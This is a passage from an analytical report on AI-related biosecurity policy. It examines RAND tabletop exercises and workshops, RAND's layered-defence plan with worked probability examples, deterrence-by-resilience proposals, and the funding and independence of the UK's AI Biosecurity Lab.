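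The evidence that the report influenced the law is strongest for the duties to publish safety protocols and report incidents, which Wiener added after the report. It is weak for whistleblower protection, which was already in the bill. The added duties were not new ideas, because SB 1047 had sought transparency about safety practices and companies had made voluntary promises in 2024. The report probably contributed most by describing a form of regulation that Newsom would sign and that experts he had chosen supported. Without it, Wiener would probably have tried again but faced a higher risk of a second veto.

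The biological evidence had a smaller effect. It gave Wiener an argument for the bill, but Biden's order had already singled out the same four kinds of weapon. No provision of SB 53 is known to depend on what the experts added after March.

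## Exercises, workshops and plans for defence

State laws on frontier AI and rules on DNA orders aim to stop someone from making a biological weapon. Policy units also advise governments on defence, which means detecting an outbreak early, finding out who caused it and producing vaccines quickly. Much of this would also help in a natural pandemic, so a government can justify it even if it doubts that chatbots help attackers. The units have developed their advice partly through role-played crises and expert workshops. In August 2026 RAND published a plan that combines defence with restrictions on AI. Two months later the UK announced a laboratory that will use AI to detect outbreaks and develop vaccines.

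### A pandemic in two hours

A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which people act out decisions in an invented crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of one such exercise at RAND, with 119 participants who included senior government officials, analysts and subject specialists. In the scenario, a virus generated with AI escaped by accident and caused a global pandemic, while several states and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons.

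The exercise belongs to a RAND series on crises that might occur on the way to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at any intellectual task. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on a different scenario, explains the usual format. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours and need no preparation. Some groups play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, with the facilitator as the national security adviser. An expert briefs them on the crisis, and they then discuss courses of action that their fictional staff have prepared and recommend one to the president. In a second turn, they get new information and decide again.

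In the virus scenario, the players' advice depended on how they answered a few questions. They disagreed about whether AI strengthens an existing threat or changes it completely, and about whether to restrict AI models or target particular actors. They also had to judge what would justify escalating the conflict and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security.

Their highest priority was to detect outbreaks earlier, and the other capabilities they wanted included better intelligence and ways to monitor the spread of such weapons. Shenk and colleagues also suggest playbooks, which are plans that officials write in advance for a particular type of crisis.

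### Reading the results

The scenario assumes that AI can produce a pandemic virus, so the exercise is not evidence that it can. The players' priorities also depend on the scenario. People who have just heard about a pandemic will want earlier warning of the next one. In the scenario that Smith and colleagues describe, uncontrolled AI agents attack computer networks, and the players wanted rapid analysis of AI systems, tougher infrastructure and a response plan. If the virus scenario had begun with the theft of an AI model, its players might have put the security of AI companies first.

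Players in the same room influence each other, so the 119 participants did not give 119 independent opinions. The results are closer to ten observations, one for each run, and all ten groups faced the same scenario. Repeating the game still helps, because one forceful player can dominate a single session but not all ten. RAND chooses players for their careers, institutional experience and knowledge, which should make the discussion realistic. However, the results do not show what officials in general would do, and people may recommend bolder action in a game than they would in office.

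Exercises are better at finding gaps than at predicting behaviour. In the cyberattack scenario, players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so they needed a quick way to identify the attacker. A government can start developing such a method before a crisis. Rich Girven, who co-wrote the report on the virus scenario, says the series is meant to improve preparedness rather than to predict events. He counts 52 runs across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play. RAND could test the playbooks by giving them to some groups and comparing their decisions with those of groups that had no playbook.

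### Workshops in Paris and Washington

In workshops, experts give their own views instead of playing a role. RAND and NTI held one with about 25 experts on 11 February 2025, during the AI Action Summit in Paris. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* reports that participants answered questionnaires beforehand, then held three sessions, on risk thresholds, research priorities and ways to work together.

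The participants proposed eight actions, including international standards, better tools for measuring risk and flexible "coalitions of the willing". *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports that they also favoured "if-then" thresholds, an approach the National Academies recommended a month later. The idea was evidently already circulating, so neither group can take sole credit if a government adopts it.

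The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) held a roundtable in Washington on 12 June 2025. According to the FAS summary, *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks*, the event drew over 50 experts, including staff from the offices of Senator Chuck Schumer and Representative Chrissy Houlahan and officials from NSCEB, the biotechnology commission that Congress created. Participants favoured several layers of protection, from safeguards on AI models and DNA order screening to monitoring and preparation for an outbreak. One participant complained that the research influencing policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and tested models from 2022.

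Participants at the roundtable also warned that BioWatch, a US government system for detecting biological agents in cities, had often raised false alarms because of naturally occurring microbes. These alarms undermined trust in the system and made a quick response harder.

The hosts of a workshop decide who attends, which affects what the group will agree on. The Paris organisers invited policymakers, AI developers, biosecurity specialists and staff from national AI safety institutes, all from advanced industrial economies. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, co-hosted and funded the FAS event. The institute's head of AI and national security wrote a paper on how to frame the risk, one of three that participants received in advance. FAS staff wrote the other two. A campaign group therefore helped frame the problem before the discussion began, though this doesn't make the conclusions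 wrong.

The published accounts are also vague about how many people agreed. The FAS summary uses phrases such as "several attendees" and "participants broadly agreed". In a group of 50, "several" could mean three people or fifteen. FAS drew up the policy options itself after the event and said that participants had not necessarily endorsed them. A count of questionnaire answers, collected before participants heard each other speak, would give officials a better idea of how much support each option had.

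RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes two later workshops that asked participants to design defences and work out how they might fail. In January 2026, RAND and the organisation Helena divided 22 people into small teams to draft the defences. The teams also identified trade-offs and what each defence would depend on. In May, 15 policy specialists turned the results into implementation plans with resources and measures of success. Such a plan is more useful to a ministry than a list of proposals that most participants supported, because officials can check whether the resources are realistic.

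### RAND's nine measures

Steph Guerra, who led RAND's August 2026 plan, and at least three of her co-authors had also written up the January workshop. The plan has nine measures and takes an approach that RAND (2026) calls "defense in depth", in which several imperfect layers support each other. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026), a journal article listed among RAND's publications, had already called for a layered defence with some of the same elements, including better disease surveillance and ways to trace an attack.

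The plan is for events at least ten times the scale of Covid-19, as Guerra confirmed in a RAND podcast. Covid-19 caused about 7 million confirmed deaths, so an event of that size would kill around 70 million people, comparable to the 1918 influenza pandemic. A plan for smaller attacks, such as the release of a toxin, might order the measures differently.

The researchers chose the measures by assessing what different kinds of attacker could do at each step from first idea to finished weapon, then looking for places where a measure would slow them down. The table groups the measures by purpose and shows which attackers each group is most likely to affect.

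| Purpose | Number of measures | What they include | Attackers most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to information and AI tools | 3 | Safeguards for open models; access to sensitive systems for approved users | Lone actors with little money or expertise |
| Screen products and customers | 1 | Wider checks on materials for biological weapons, including DNA orders | Lone actors |
| Detect misuse | 2 | Real-time monitoring of AI use; sharing of warning signs | Groups able to get round single barriers |
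| Deter attacks | 3 | Early warning, attribution and rapid response to outbreaks | Well-funded groups and states |

The plan assumes that a government can stop a lone actor by cutting off materials or information. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which reprints RAND's summary, adds that states and other well-resourced attackers might be "immune to access controls". RAND proposes to deter them by making an attack look costly and unlikely to achieve much.

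A capable group might question several AI models, order DNA from several suppliers and buy equipment elsewhere. Each company would see only ambiguous activity, but the pattern could be obvious to someone who saw all of it. RAND therefore wants a central system for sharing warnings, which no company or agency could build alone. It also found that several of the measures would be ineffective if only the United States adopted them.

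Sharing weak signals could produce too many false alarms, as happened with BioWatch. If a system monitored a million legitimate users and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, investigators would have to sort through 1,000 false alarms to find perhaps a handful of attackers, or none. Combining signals from several companies could reduce the errors, but the companies would have to share information about customers who have done nothing wrong.

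One layer of defence, tamper-resistant safeguards on AI models, may not be achievable. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra describes a study of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The models were nearly as capable as the leading closed ones, and their safeguards were cheap and easy to remove. She said it was unclear whether developers would ever be able to make safeguards that resist tampering.

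### How layers combine

Suppose three layers each stop half of all attackers. If getting past one layer says nothing about an attacker's chance at the next, then

chance of getting past all three = ½ × ½ × ½ = 12.5%

so about 13 of every 100 attackers get through. But some attackers are better than others at getting past every layer. Suppose half of them are skilled and have an 80% chance at each layer, while the other half are beginners with a 20% chance. Each layer, taken on its own, still lets through half of those who try it. But 50 × 0.8³, or about 26, of the skilled attackers now get past all three, along with almost none of the beginners. Twice as many attackers succeed as the simple multiplication predicted.

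The table uses the same invented numbers and adds a fourth layer of the same kind.

| Chance of getting past each layer | Past three layers, of 100 attackers | Past four layers, of 100 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for everyone | 13 | 6 |
| 80% for skilled attackers, 20% for beginners | 26 | 21 |
| 100% for skilled attackers, 0% for beginners | 50 | 50 |

The fourth layer halves the number of successful attackers in the first row. It cuts the number by only a fifth in the second row, because almost all the remaining attackers are skilled, and doesn't reduce it at all in the third.

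A fourth layer that stopped 80% of the skilled attackers but only 20% of the beginners would help much more. In the second case, about 5 attackers would get past all four layers, instead of 21. This supports RAND's decision to match its measures to different attackers. Deterrence might be such a layer, since a state has more to lose from discovery than a lone fanatic, but nobody has measured how well it works against biological weapons.

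Layers can also fail together for a technical reason. Someone who runs an open model on a private computer, with its safeguards removed, avoids both the developer's refusals and its monitoring. A state that makes its own DNA avoids both order screening and the warnings that suppliers would share. A government that counted these layers as independent would overestimate its protection. Shared warnings could make suppliers' checks reinforce each other, because a supplier that turned an attacker away would alert the others. RAND's case for a central system is therefore stronger than the case for adding more barriers.

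### Preparedness as a deterrent

Governments usually think of public health preparedness as a way to limit the damage from an outbreak. Axios noted that RAND's plan also treats it as a deterrent, since attackers may give up if they expect an outbreak to be quickly contained and traced. Guerra told Axios that AI in biology had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds, so there may still be time to build these defences.

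The same month, a Harvard group led by Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, formerly President Biden's homeland security adviser, built a strategy on this idea. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) aims to make adversaries doubt that an attack would succeed, spread or bring them any advantage. It argues that the older forms of deterrence, by denial and by punishment, are increasingly insufficient. The strategy looks a lot like deterrence by denial, which also works by convincing an attacker that an attack will fail. Its main addition is the range of measures, from wastewater monitoring to the supply of drug ingredients.

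The group proposes that Congress set legal requirements for how much of the country a biological monitoring system must cover and how quickly it must detect a threat. A Biological Early Warning Trust Fund would pay for the system over several years and release emergency money automatically. The government would also turn FELIX, an intelligence research programme for detecting signs of genetic engineering, into a permanent service. The group wants these defences in addition to binding regulation, including compulsory biosecurity tests of advanced AI models before release.

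Deterrence cannot prevent an accident, which is how the pandemic in RAND's exercise began. It may also fail against people who do not care what happens to them or who expect never to be identified. Early detection and vaccines would still save lives in all these cases, and good attribution could stop a government from retaliating against the wrong country. The case for spending on detection, vaccines and attribution is therefore stronger than the deterrence theory used to justify it.

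The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense reached similar conclusions in July 2026. After a public meeting on AI in June, it made AI the sixteenth technology priority in its Apollo Program, a plan for US biodefence. The Atlantic Council, which hosts the commission, lists the investments it wants in disease surveillance, medical countermeasures, forensics, model testing and DNA screening.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites controlled trials as showing significant gains from AI for people with modest scientific backgrounds. That is a fair description of the tests done on computers, but in Active Site's laboratory trial, beginners with AI were no more likely to finish the core tasks than those without it.

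The three bodies that recommended much the same things within two months did not work in isolation, so their agreement may be weaker than it looks. RAND's Jason Matheny was one of the Harvard group's core advisers. Sherwood-Randall also thanked Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI, for his insights.

### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

The AI Biosecurity Lab, which the UK government announced in October 2026, puts some of these ideas into practice. Its first tasks are to detect emerging threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The official text in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer describes it as an independent non-profit with its own scientific advisory committee. The lab will work with the UK Health Security Agency, the animal health agency and the defence laboratory Dstl, and help the medicines regulator prepare for drugs designed with AI.

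Think tanks had proposed different arrangements. The best-known British plan appeared in *A New National Purpose*, a Tony Blair Institute paper by the former prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague. Blair and Hague (2025) argued that ministers were moving too slowly on biosecurity and that biosecurity could also bring economic growth. The table compares their main proposals with what the government announced.

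| Blair and Hague, May 2025 | UK announcement, October 2026 |
|---|---|
| A small taskforce of biotechnology experts in the Cabinet Office, under a national biosecurity adviser | An independent organisation outside government departments |
| An accelerator, BRIVA, to fund biosecurity research and speed up medical countermeasures | The Lab speeds up countermeasures through its own research and partnerships |
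| "Lab hotels" that make products in normal times and switch to emergency production | No equivalent |
| Wastewater sampling at airports and seaports to detect any pathogen | Earlier detection is a main aim, but with no specific airport scheme |
| A legal duty to buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders | Not included |

The accelerator and the Lab are the closest match because they have a similar purpose, but an accelerator mainly pays other organisations to do research, while the Lab will have its own technical staff. The proposed taskforce would have given biosecurity more weight at the centre of government, which an outside laboratory cannot easily do. The Lab also differs from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's 2024 request that the government assess biological AI tools and fund research into safeguards for them.

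Some of the defences that Blair and Hague wanted would be cheap. They estimated that a pilot at three airports would cost about £6 million a year and provide 30,000 samples. They also cited the government's estimate that a catastrophic pandemic has a 5% to 25% chance of starting within five years, and a figure of at least £310 billion for the cost of Covid-19 to the UK. The low end of that range is about a 1% chance each year, which means an expected loss of roughly £3 billion a year if the next pandemic costs as much as Covid-19. The pilot would pay for itself if it reduced that loss by 0.2%.

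Unlike the economic case for compulsory DNA screening, this calculation does not require guessing how often attacks will happen, but it assumes that the government will act quickly on a warning.

The government was already funding such defences. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports another £65 million for surveillance and countermeasures, announced alongside the Lab, and £120 million for the AI Security Institute. The UK government's biosecurity implementation report for July 2025 to July 2026 lists earlier investments, including a network of national biosecurity centres, and records the opening of a Moderna vaccine factory.

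### Dependence on AI companies

Up to two thirds of the Lab's £300 million would come from companies, and little if any of that would be money the Lab can spend freely. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and the British company Basecamp Research will contribute expertise and tools.

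Credits cannot pay for laboratory staff, test materials or wastewater samples, so the £100 million of public money will have to cover most of these costs unless philanthropists add to it. The credits may also cost the companies much less than the headline figure if they are valued at customer prices. The access may be worth more to the Lab than the credits, since some of the models best at biology are not on general sale. For example, Anthropic withholds some biological research abilities from the public version of its most capable model, according to Axios.

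This arrangement gives the companies some influence over the Lab. They could change the terms of access or withdraw a model that its researchers rely on. They also benefit from being seen to help with a danger that their own products may increase. Having three competing developers as partners makes the Lab less dependent on any one of them, and the Lab will not regulate them. But the government needs impartial advice about their models, and a laboratory that relies on the companies' goodwill may be reluctant to report unwelcome findings. The AI Security Institute, which tests models, is better placed to give that advice as long as it remains separate.

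The government and the companies also have personal connections. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Reid, 2026) quotes praise for the Lab from Matt Clifford, who heads international affairs at Anthropic and used to be the prime minister's AI adviser. There is no public evidence that he negotiated the agreement. Reid describes the Lab as part of a wider strategy of creating institutions outside departments to study and use AI. Such institutions can hire quickly, but Parliament may find it harder to see how they make decisions, especially when companies provide much of what they use.

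The government has not yet named the advisory committee or explained how the Lab will handle conflicts of interest. It could reduce its dependence on the companies by publishing the terms of their support and making sure its main systems work with more than one company's models.

### Evidence of influence

Senior officials took part in the exercises, which is evidence of contact between the organisers and government. But no public document shows that a government adopted a playbook or built a capability because of the virus scenario.

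The evidence for the Paris workshop is similar. NTI reports that experts from the AI safety institutes thought working with outside specialists would help them, but NTI co-hosted the workshop. The summit was also a poor place to reach ministers on this subject. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how the French hosts shifted the focus to innovation and investment, while presentations on security threats took place in hotels around the city.

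The FAS roundtable has a more specific connection to a later decision. Houlahan's office sent someone to it, and fourteen months later Houlahan introduced a bill for compulsory DNA screening. Stronger screening was one of the options FAS listed, but this is weak evidence that the roundtable influenced the bill, because NSCEB had recommended compulsory screening two months before the roundtable and its officials also attended.

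RAND's plan has had little time to influence anyone, and RAND was still promoting it with a webinar in December. Guerra's earlier government jobs should help the plan reach officials. According to RAND's *AI and Biosecurity* (2026), part of the plan's funding came from a gift recommended by Coefficient Giving, the foundation at the centre of the earlier dispute over Biden's AI order. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings.

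The UK's Lab shares two aims with the plan, early warning and rapid response, but an agreement involving four companies probably took more than two months to arrange. Blair and Hague had much more time to influence it. The evidence that they did is still only a loose similarity between texts, because the Lab is structured differently from anything they proposed and many others had wanted faster vaccines since Covid-19. The official announcement names the four companies and lists what each will contribute, but it doesn't credit any think tank with the idea.
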